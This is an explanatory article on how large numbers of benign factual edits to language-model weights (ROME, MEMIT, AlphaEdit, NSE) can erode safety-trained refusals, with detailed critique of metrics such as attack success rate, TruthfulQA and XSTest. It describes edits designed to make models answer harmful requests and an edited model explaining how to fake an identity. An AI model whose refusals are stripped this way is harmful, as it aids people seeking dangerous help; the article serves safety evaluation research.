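# How harmless factual edits can damage a language model's safety training

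## How facts are edited in model weights, and what safety training adds

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is a set of techniques for changing what a trained language model outputs about chosen facts. Most of these techniques alter a small part of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong, and others go out of date, such as who owns a company. Retraining the whole model for every correction costs too much, so since around 2020 researchers have looked for ways to edit individual facts in a trained model.

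The weights that hold facts also hold the results of safety training, the stage in which developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. An edit that updates the name of a prime minister therefore changes numbers that may also affect how the model answers a request for bomb-making instructions. Several research groups have found that ordinary edits can disturb refusals when made in large numbers.

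### One edit, step by step

Researchers who edit models represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in a certain city, and the object is Seattle. Given a prompt built from the subject and relation, the unedited model continues with "Seattle". An edit replaces the object with a new one, o*, such as Paris, and succeeds if the model then continues with "Paris". Because triples have a direction, changing the answer to "Which landmark stands in Seattle?" requires a separate edit.

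The dominant methods for editing facts, called locate-then-edit, rely on a particular view of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, its hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Locate-then-edit methods treat the second matrix, W, as a lookup table whose input is a key vector k, representing a fact's subject and relation, and whose output is a value vector v = Wk, representing what the model has stored about them.

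The editor first chooses which layers to change, usually by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt. The first, clean run produces "Seattle". In the second, corrupted run, researchers add noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the model tends to lose the answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single hidden state from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state matters for recalling the fact. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. At that position, feed-forward outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6, so editors target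 feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

Despite their name, these methods choose which layers to edit once per model instead of locating each fact separately, so a thousand edits on unrelated subjects all change the same few matrices. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the default is layer 6, chosen from averaged tracing results (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use fixed layers for each model, editing layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layers 7 to 10 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

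Next the editor needs a key and a value for the new fact. To get the key, the editor runs short texts that end in the subject's name through the model and averages the vectors entering W at the name's last token. To get the value, the editor freezes all the weights and adjusts the layer's output at that token directly, using gradient descent, until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. The original method adds a penalty that keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that changing the city does not also change what the model says the Space Needle is. The resulting vector, v*, is what the layer would have to return for the model to output the new fact.

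What remains is to change W so that it does return v*. The editor adds a matrix Δ to W, and picks the Δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here W is the original matrix, with one column per key entry and one row per value entry. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of V₁ are their target values in the same order. K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values of the knowledge that should be preserved. ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The K₁ term measures how far the edited matrix's outputs are from the new values, and the K₀ term measures how far they are from the old ones. Because the original matrix already returns the old values (WK₀ = V₀), the K₀ term reduces to ‖ΔK₀‖².

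This is a least-squares problem, and Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived its solution in closed form:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

The residual R is the difference between the target values and the values the old matrix returns. The superscript T transposes a matrix and the exponent −1 inverts it. The inverted bracket keeps the weight change small in directions where the preserved keys have large components and allows it to be larger where their components are small. This protects the old facts only partly. When a new fact's key points in a similar direction to an old key, storing the new fact also changes the value returned for the old key.

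Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so the true K₀ is unknown and editors estimate K₀K₀ᵀ from a sample of text. They multiply the estimate by a factor λ, typically 15,000, which sets the weight of old knowledge relative to new. According to *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the usual sample is 100,000 triples from Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a sensible choice for protecting facts, but it has hardly any text in which someone asks for help with a crime and is refused, so the standard objective contains no term aimed at refusals. Refusals survive an edit only to the extent that they depend on the same directions as encyclopedic facts, or on directions that the edit happens not to change.

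### The main editing methods

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) comes from the 2022 paper that used the Space Needle example. It writes one fact into one layer by changing the weights so that the key k* maps exactly to the new value v*, or (W + Δ)k* = v*, while changing the layer's output for other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues built it to study how models store facts, not for large-scale use.

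MEMIT, from the mass-editing paper, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It edits these layers from lowest to highest, dividing the remaining gap to the target equally among the layers not yet edited, and recomputes the model's internal vectors after each edit. MEMIT fits new facts approximately, using the least-squares compromise described above, whereas ROME fits them exactly.

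AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a projection. It multiplies Δ by a matrix P that removes every part of the change that would affect the preserved keys, so ΔPK₀ = 0 and the outputs for those keys don't change. An extra term, ‖ΔPKₚ‖², protects the keys Kₚ of earlier edits. In practice few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ up to 0.01 as zero. Even then, the protection covers only what the Wikipedia sample represents.

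*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NSE, a method designed for long series of edits. NSE always computes target values from the model's original weights, because values computed from already edited weights led to heavy degradation over many rounds. It updates only the weights attached to the most active neurons, and it edits again any fact whose hidden state is still too far from its target.

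Two further methods reduce a weight change made by another editor. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRUNE, which shrinks the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions) of the accumulated change to keep the edited matrix from becoming overly sensitive to small disturbances. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECT, which keeps the entries of Δ that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero.

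Some editing methods leave the model's original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate memory. Jiang and colleagues object that such methods in general need more storage with every edit. SERAC sends queries about edited facts through an additional set of parameters.

### Many edits at once, and many in a row

Experiments with hundreds or thousands of facts can apply them in two ways. Batch editing changes the weights once for many facts. Sequential editing makes a series of changes, each computed on the model that the previous one produced, so after N rounds an original weight matrix W becomes W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N. Most large experiments combine the two. For example, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) edits 2,000 facts in batches of 100, which makes twenty successive updates.

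Making many edits in sequence can damage a model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT, reports that ROME performed well on GPT-J for up to 10 edits but was already degrading at 32. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods over 5,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B. Most collapsed well before the 3,000th edit, meaning that the edited model scored at chance level on tests or produced incoherent text. AlphaEdit lasted longest. Collapse complicates safety studies because a model that produces gibberish neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it. A change in the number of harmful answers then reveals little about the model's safety training, so experimenters need to measure general ability as well as refusals.

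### CounterFact, ZsRE and the usual scores

Almost all of these experiments draw their edits from two collections. One of them, CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with ROME, has 21,919 records, and the new object in every record is false. For example, one edit changes Pierre Curie's field of work from physics to medicine. The new objects are deliberately false so that the model considers them unlikely before the edit, and a high probability afterward must come from the edit.

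Each CounterFact record comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about neighbours, subjects for which the original object is true and should remain so. Three scores follow from these:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the editing prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on rephrased prompts.
- Specificity, also called locality, is the share of neighbour prompts on which the correct old object still beats the new one. If Robert Millikan becomes a medical scientist because someone edited Pierre Curie, specificity falls.

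A test of 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, from the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues, gives an idea of the range (all figures in per cent):

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| After ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| After MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Every score in the table compares two probabilities, so a model that responded at random would score near 50 on all three, as GPT-J did after editing with ROME. MEMIT wrote nearly all the facts but lowered specificity by about ten points.

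ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a set of questions and answers. Its rephrased questions come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back again. Edits drawn from ZsRE can be true or invented, depending on the version. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", the paper that introduced MEMIT, uses 10,000 real-world facts from ZsRE to test the insertion of correct information. Gu and colleagues describe a version whose target answers are plausible alternatives drawn from a smaller model's top predictions. Papers do not always specify which version they used.

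The scores also mean something different on ZsRE. Efficacy there usually requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than the old one. Specificity is usually measured on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues warn that this is a weak test of damage, since edits are most likely to affect closely related subjects. Fang and colleagues measured a specificity of 31.9% for LLaMA3-8B before any edit, so a score of 33% after thousands of ZsRE edits means the model answers about as many of those questions correctly as it did before.

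Neighbour prompts, like editing prompts, are about harmless facts. An editing method can therefore score well on efficacy, generalization and specificity even if it changes the model's answers to harmful requests. To detect such changes, researchers have to measure those answers separately, most often by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test questions that get an unsafe answer.

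### Safety alignment and the benign edit

A language model that has had only its main training continues whatever text it receives, including a request for instructions to hurt someone. Developers change this with safety alignment, a further round of training that makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely. Typically they train the model on examples of good answers and then on ratings of its own answers, so that it becomes more likely to give answers that raters prefer. The most visible result is that the model refuses requests such as how to make a nerve agent. Some commercial services add separate filters around the model, but the model's own refusals are produced by its weights, just as the answer "Seattle" is.

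Early editing researchers had little reason to study refusals. ROME, for example, was tested on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are plain text predictors without safety training and had no refusals to lose. Wang and colleagues edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which have gone through safety alignment, so damage to refusals can show up in models like these.

An edit is benign if its content is harmless and its author does not want to change the model's safety behaviour. The content does not have to be true.

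Suppose a country elects a new head of government and an operator updates the name in a model. The edit is benign because the new fact is true and harmless, and the operator only wants the model to be accurate.

Suppose a researcher tests an editor by giving a long-dead composer an invented birthplace. This edit is benign too, even though the statement is false, because it helps nobody do harm and the researcher isn't trying to weaken the model's refusals. Most CounterFact edits are of this kind. Other false edits are not benign because of their content, such as an invented drug dose that might injure a patient. Wang and colleagues point out that misinformation often looks benign, which makes it hard for an automatic safeguard to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

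An edit that makes a model answer a question about building a weapon is not benign, even if the answer is accurate, because the content is dangerous and the purpose is to get an answer the model would have refused to give. To study edits of this type, Wang and colleagues assembled 500 malicious instructions, each with an affirmative response as its editing target. Unsafe answers may increase after such edits simply because the edits worked as intended, whereas an increase after a series of edits that insert invented birthplaces means that the editing changed something it did not target.

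*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model by training it on additional examples, can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. Editing changes only a few matrices and penalises side effects on a sample of old knowledge, which might make it less damaging than fine-tuning. But that sample does not represent refusals, and thousands of edits accumulate in the same few layers, so editing could still weaken them.

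## Measuring safety after editing, and the first broad test

Because specificity covers only harmless facts, it can hold steady while a model loses its refusals. Wang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with NSE in two runs of 1,000 edits each. One run used only CounterFact facts, and the other replaced half of them with malicious questions and affirmative answers. The attack success rate (ASR) was 13.0% after the harmless run and 54.7% after the half-malicious one, as expected given the malicious edits. But specificity was 82.5% after the harmless run and 85.9% after the half-malicious one. By specificity alone, the half-malicious run would have seemed slightly less damaging, probably because fewer of its edits overwrote facts.

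### Multiple-choice tests of truthfulness and toxicity

Some researchers measure safety with existing benchmarks such as *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In the original version, the model writes an answer and a person judges whether it is true. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also rated how informative the answers were.

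The multiple-choice versions take less compute and don't require the model to write anything. The researcher only computes the probability that the model assigns to each listed answer. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) gives the usual definitions. In MC1, each question has four or five options, one of them true, and the model scores a point if the true option has the highest probability. Random choice would score 20 to 25%. In MC2, several answers can be true, and the score is the share of probability that falls on them.

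*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the benchmark's creators, describes TruthfulQA as covering a narrow part of truthfulness, which is itself only one part of safety. The score also depends on what the model knows. In 2021, models that knew more tended to score lower. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. By the time of the later post, the highest-scoring models were often the most capable ones. An edit that damages a model's knowledge could therefore raise or lower its TruthfulQA score. Also, none of the benchmark's 817 questions is a request that a safe model should refuse.

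ToxiGen is a collection of hateful and harmless machine-written statements about minority groups. The model being tested labels each statement as one or the other, and its score is the share of correct labels. Recognising hateful text is a different skill from refusing to write it, so a model could label every statement correctly and still produce hateful text on request, or label badly and still refuse.

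### Measures based on the model's own answers

The attack success rate (ASR) comes closer to measuring what refusal training is meant to achieve. The researcher sends the edited model a set of harmful questions, and a classifier (a second model trained for this purpose) marks each free-text answer as safe or unsafe. Irrelevant remarks and empty strings count as safe, as refusals do.

Some answers are hard to classify as refusals or compliance. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with NSE on partly malicious data, first declined to give information on illegal activities and then explained how to create a fake identity. A search for typical refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, so the classifier has to assess the whole answer. In another of their examples, an edited Qwen3-4B-Instruct agreed to supply a film actor's home address but gave the number 1000000000000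 in place of a street. Nobody could use that address, but a yes-or-no measure cannot distinguish such an answer from a real leak.

A harmfulness score (HS) is meant to capture such differences of degree. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate how harmful each answer was. The average scores they report for edited models range from 1.35 to 4.35. To check GPT-5's ratings, three people rated answers to 100 malicious questions from four versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each edited with a different method. GPT-5 and all three people gave the version edited with AlphaEdit the highest average, 2.91 from GPT-5 and between 2.74 and 3.06 from the people. They agreed less on small differences. GPT-5 rated the NSE version slightly safer than the MEMIT version (2.02 against 2.09), but two of the three people rated the MEMIT version clearly safer, so a gap of a tenth of a point between two editing methods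 means little.

A model that refuses too much also gets a low ASR, and XSTest helps detect this. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) describes XSTest as 250 safe prompts whose wording looks sensitive. Refusing a prompt of this type, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, is an error. XSTest is of little use alone, because a model that complied with every request, even harmful ones, would make no errors on it.

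### Up to 10,000 edits on Llama-2 and Mistral

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early broad test of how editing affects a model's other abilities, including its safety. The main comparison covers ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and three other editors. KN changes individual neurons that it identifies as storing a fact. PMET is a relative of MEMIT that takes attention outputs into account when it computes target values. MEND uses a separately trained network to turn the training signal for a new fact into a weight change.

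Li and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow requests (for Llama-2, this is called the chat model). They also edited GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models of different sizes. They inserted CounterFact facts one at a time and tested the models at several points between 1 and 1,000 edits. Four benchmarks measured general ability, including MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

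On the base version of Llama-2-7B, which scored 45.9% on MMLU before editing, KN failed first. After ten edits the model scored zero, and its answer to a mathematics problem was the phrase "in the English" over and over. With ROME, the MMLU score was 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. MEMIT kept the model at 44.3% for 100 edits, but by 500 the score was zero. PMET and MEND held up best, both with 45.7% after 1,000 edits. (One sentence of the paper lists MEND among the methods that degrade, which its own figures contradict.)

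This ranking applies to Llama-2 and may not hold for other models. On the base version of Mistral-7B, PMET reduced all four general scores to zero within 20 edits, while KN left the MMLU score intact after ten edits. MEND was not available for Mistral.

Li and colleagues also conclude that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly. The clearest evidence is from MEMIT on Llama-2, where 100 edits lowered the base model's GSM8K score from 14.4% to 9.9% and the chat model's only from 20.3% to 18.5%. On Mistral, however, MEMIT did more damage to the instruction-tuned model, which scored zero on MMLU after 100 edits while the base model still scored 24.6%. The ROME results on Llama-2 don't support or weaken the conclusion, because the published base and chat scores are nearly identical at every number of edits (27.01% and 27.00% on MMLU after 50), which suggests that both sets came from one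 model.

In their most extreme test, Li and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, that many edits take about 120 hours on one graphics processor. The edited models returned an empty string or random characters regardless of the input. The researchers call this the muting effect.

### Did dozens of edits compromise safety?

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety, including in models with safety training. Their evidence is scores on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, both multiple-choice benchmarks. They present these as tests of how edited models handle malicious prompts, but neither benchmark gives a model the chance to refuse.

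The safety and MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B are below, in per cent. PMET is omitted because its published safety scores for the base model match ROME's to within 0.01 points at every edit count from 1 to 100. The two editors had very different effects on general ability, so the match is probably a copying error.

| | Base: TruthfulQA | Base: ToxiGen | Base: MMLU | Chat: TruthfulQA | Chat: ToxiGen | Chat: MMLU |
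|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.2 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| ROME, 20 edits | 24.1 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| ROME, 50 | 24.1 | 41.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 | 27.0 |
| ROME, 100 | 27.3 | 49.8 | 0.1 | 29.7 | 51.4 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT, 20 | 24.6 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| MEMIT, 50 | 24.0 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
| MEMIT, 100 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
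| MEND, 1,000 | 24.9 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 29.5 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| KN, 10 | 23.5 | 43.3 | 0 | 22.8 | 43.3 | 0 |
| KN, 50 | 24.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 24.0 | 45.9 | 0 |

The chat model matters most here because it is the one with safety training. After 20 edits with ROME or MEMIT, its TruthfulQA score was within about a point of the unedited model's. A score near 30% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a difference this small could be chance. After 50 edits, the score was two points lower with MEMIT, which is still weak evidence of a real decline. It was five points lower with ROME, but if the published MMLU figure is right, the model had also lost much of its general ability by then.

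The best evidence for the paper's conclusion is the chat model's result after 100 MEMIT edits. Its TruthfulQA score fell by more than five points while its MMLU score hardly moved, so general collapse doesn't explain the drop. The content of the edits might explain it, because a model edited with 100 of CounterFact's false statements may do worse on a test of truthfulness even if it refuses harmful requests exactly as before.

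ToxiGen is even less informative. The base model edited with KN scored 43.3% after 10 edits and 56.7% after 50, with an MMLU score of zero both times. The two ToxiGen scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model gave every statement the same label, the less common one after 10 edits and the more common one after 50. Other collapsed models in the study also got these scores. A model that always gave the more common label would thus score 56.7%, which is higher than any of the four unedited models scored. The two Llama-2 models scored 42.8% and 51.8%, and the two Mistral models scored 42.5% and 49.0%.

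Li and colleagues noticed that safety scores improved after 100 edits with many methods, and suggested that severe disruption of the model's knowledge was the cause. The table supports this explanation. After 100 edits with ROME, the base model scored better than the unedited one on both safety benchmarks but could answer almost no exam questions. The study shows convincingly that many editors wreck a model within about a hundred edits. Its two safety benchmarks can't show whether refusals weaken before that happens.

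### How a broken model can look safe

Switching to the ASR does not remove the problem. Suppose a researcher asks an unedited model and three edited versions of it 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. The numbers below are invented.

| | Unedited | Weakened | Broken | Refuses too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions: unsafe answers | 12 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful questions: refusals | 88 | 80 | 9 | 98 |
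| Harmful questions: gibberish | 0 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| ASR | 12% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Harmless questions: useful answers | 97 | 96 | 11 | 45 |

The broken model's ASR is half that of the unedited model, but it refused only 9 of 100 harmful questions, and 6 of its 15 readable answers (40%) were unsafe. The 40% figure isn't a fair measure of its safety either, because the few questions that still get a readable answer may differ from the rest. The researcher cannot tell how editing changed this model's tendency to refuse. The version that refuses too much has the lowest ASR, but it is useless for more than half of the harmless questions.

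Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they used AlphaEdit to edit Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mixtures of CounterFact facts and malicious instructions. When the malicious share rose from 20% to 50%, the ASR fell from 53.6% to 31.0%, although one would expect more malicious edits to do more harm. The average HS barely changed (3.41 and 3.36), so the apparent improvement in safety showed up only in the ASR. The MMLU score also fell, from 0.41 to 0.35, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ASR to a degraded model that tended to give vague answers. They suspect that a loss of general ability also explains a smaller dip in the ASR during purely harmless editing.

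### What a sound test needs

To find out whether editing has damaged refusals, a researcher has to give the model requests it should refuse and collect free-text answers, not just the probabilities it assigns to ready-made options. The classifier or judge should assess the whole of each answer. Recording refusals, unsafe answers and unusable output separately also helps, because the ASR groups refusals with unusable output.

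A test of general ability must be run alongside the safety test, on the same edited model and after the same number of edits. Li and colleagues did this well. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a related effect: when an attack disguises a request, a system below a certain level of capability responds harmlessly because it fails to interpret the prompt.

Coherence needs its own check, because an ability score may not show how the model writes. There is a precedent in work on models whose refusals were deliberately removed. *Fool's Gold* (2026) measures refusals in such models and also sets a limit on degenerate output for harmful and for harmless prompts. But readable text does not guarantee ability. In a mathematics problem that Li and colleagues use as an example, Llama-2-7B still wrote out its calculation in fluent sentences after 50 edits with MEMIT, but arrived at 306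 instead of the correct answer, 366. Catching that error requires a test of ability, because a coherence check would pass the answer.

The test should also include harmless requests, both ordinary ones and ones that sound sensitive, like those in XSTest. If the edited model refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike, it has become less useful, and its lower ASR doesn't show that it is better at telling them apart. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports over-refusal and usefulness alongside ASR for a Llama-2 model edited with ROME.

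All of these figures need an unedited control, because safety-trained models give some unsafe answers even before editing. On the questions used by Wang and colleagues, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 12.3% and the unedited Qwen3-4B-Instruct had 9.7%. An ASR of 13% after editing would be almost no change for Llama but a rise of about a third for Qwen. The control should get the same questions, settings and judge, so that the researcher can count how many answers changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way. The number of questions also matters, because with 100 questions an ASR of 12% has a standard error of about three points. A stricter design adds a second control, a model with random noise of about the same size as the edits added to its weights, to test whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect.

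## Thousands of harmless edits and the answers to harmful requests

Wang and colleagues ran what appears to be the most direct test of whether harmless edits weaken refusals. They edited two safety-trained models using only facts from CounterFact and, after every 500 edits, measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful questions. They ran a separate series for each of three editing methods (NSE, MEMIT and AlphaEdit), making up to 2,500 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 3,500 to Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The results help motivate SAME, their own editing method meant to protect refusals, so they had some stake in finding a problem.

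The safety classifier they used came from a different group. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained it on hand-labelled answers and reported about 97% accuracy in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024).

The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Edits | Llama: NSE | Llama: MEMIT | Llama: AlphaEdit | Qwen: NSE | Qwen: MEMIT | Qwen: AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
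| None | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 1,500 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| 2,500 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| 3,000 | – | – | – | 13.4 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| 3,500 | – | – | – | 17.4 | 10.7 | collapsed |

All six series ended with a higher rate than the unedited model, though MEMIT on Qwen was only one point higher. The increases came late. With AlphaEdit on Llama, the rate climbed from 1,000 edits onward and peaked at 2,000. With NSE on Llama, it barely changed over the first 2,000 edits, then rose by more than three points. With NSE on Qwen, it rose slowly from 1,000 edits until the series ended.

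The usual editing scores were poor indicators of this. On Llama, efficacy was at least 99% at every measurement with all three editors. Specificity fell, but its decline did not track the decline in safety. After 500 edits with AlphaEdit, the attack success rate was still the same as the unedited model's, although specificity had already fallen to 66.1%, compared with about 86% for the other two editors. Over the next 1,500 edits, specificity fell only another 5.5 points, while the share of unsafe answers rose by 8.7 points.

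Wang and colleagues do not state how many facts went into each update, which may matter a good deal. When Li and colleagues used MEMIT to insert facts one at a time, they had wrecked the base version of Llama-2-7B by the 500th edit. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 0.57 on MMLU after 1,000 MEMIT edits. Larger batches or the newer model could explain the difference.

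### How much of the rise could be chance

The size of the sampling error depends on the number of harmful questions, which Wang and colleagues also do not report, but the decimals in their results help narrow it down. In a related test with malicious edits, they give rates to two decimal places, such as 19.71%, 20.86% and 32.43%, which correspond to 138, 146 and 227 answers out of 700. Every rate in the table above also corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 700, which is why none ends in .2, .5 or .8.

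One known set of that size is BeaverTails-Eval, the evaluation part of a public collection of harmful questions. It has 700 unsafe prompts in 14 risk categories, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues drew their malicious editing data from BeaverTails too. The collection's ordinary test set would not fit, since it has 3,021 question-and-answer pairs, according to *SAFETY-J* (2024). The figure of 700 is therefore a fairly safe inference.

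On that basis the unedited Llama gave 86 unsafe answers, and the version with 2,000 AlphaEdit edits gave 147. The standard error of the difference between two such rates, p₁ and p₂, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/700 + p₂(1 − p₂)/700 )

For 12.3% and 21.0% this comes to 1.98 percentage points, so the rise of 8.7 points is about 4.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly once in 100,000 comparisons, whereas a gap of two standard errors turns up about once in twenty. The same calculation for the last measurement of each series, and for the AlphaEdit peak on Llama, gives:

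| Model and editor | Edits | Unsafe answers out of 700, before and after | Rise in points | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 86, 147 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 2,500 | 86, 125 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama, NSE | 2,500 | 86, 115 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 2,500 | 86, 104 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, NSE | 3,500 | 68, 122 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 3,000 | 68, 109 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
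| Qwen, MEMIT | 3,500 | 68, 75 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The experiment includes 35 measurements of edited models, so one or two might pass the two-standard-error mark by chance. The rises for AlphaEdit on Llama and NSE on Qwen are far too large to be chance, and both built up over several measurements. The rise for NSE on Llama is much less certain because it only narrowly exceeds two standard errors and appears in a single measurement, after four between 13.0% and 13.1%.

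The experiment neither establishes nor rules out a rise for MEMIT on either model. On Llama, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of one point to a rise of about six.

These figures are calculated as if the answers before and after editing were independent samples, which they probably are not. The edited models presumably received the same questions as the unedited ones, and a question that gets an unsafe answer from one version is more likely to get one from another. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the questions whose result changed. If every question that the unedited Llama answered unsafely was also answered unsafely after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, then 61 questions changed, all for the worse, and the rise is 7.8 standard errors. If no question was answered unsafely both times, 233 questions changed and the rise is 4.0 standard errors. Both results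 are well beyond chance. For MEMIT on Llama, the same two extremes give 4.2 and 1.3 standard errors, so answer-by-answer results could show whether that rise is beyond chance, which the percentages alone do not establish.

Classifier errors are a smaller worry if the error rates stay the same before and after editing, because they would then make a real rise look slightly smaller. If the classifier mislabelled 3% of safe answers and 3% of unsafe ones, the true rate for the unedited Llama would be about 9.9% instead of 12.3%, and the true rise at the AlphaEdit peak would be 9.3 points instead of 8.7. To create a false rise, the classifier would have to make more mistakes on the edited model's answers than on the original's.

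A calculation of this kind doesn't account for the choice of facts. The results come from a single run, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with the paper. Another 2,000 CounterFact facts, or the same ones in a different order, might do more or less damage. Two of the paper's tables may show how much a repeat could differ. For Qwen after 1,000 harmless CounterFact edits with NSE, the table arranged by number of edits gives 7.4%, while the one arranged by share of malicious edits gives 9.1% for what should be the same condition. This may be a copying error. If it reflects a second run, repeating the same experiment changed the number of unsafe answers by 12 out of 700. That is as large as many of the differences in the first 1,000 edits but far smaller than the 61 extra unsafe answers at the AlphaEdit peak.

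### Small changes in the first 1,000 edits

Wang and colleagues also made 1,000 harmless edits to the same two models using ZsRE question-and-answer pairs, and 1,000 to a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using CounterFact. The table compares the resulting attack success rates, in per cent, with the CounterFact results after the same number of edits.

| 1,000 harmless edits | Unedited | NSE | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
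|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 12.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 12.3 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 9.7 | 7.4 or 9.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ZsRE | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CounterFact | not reported | 13.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

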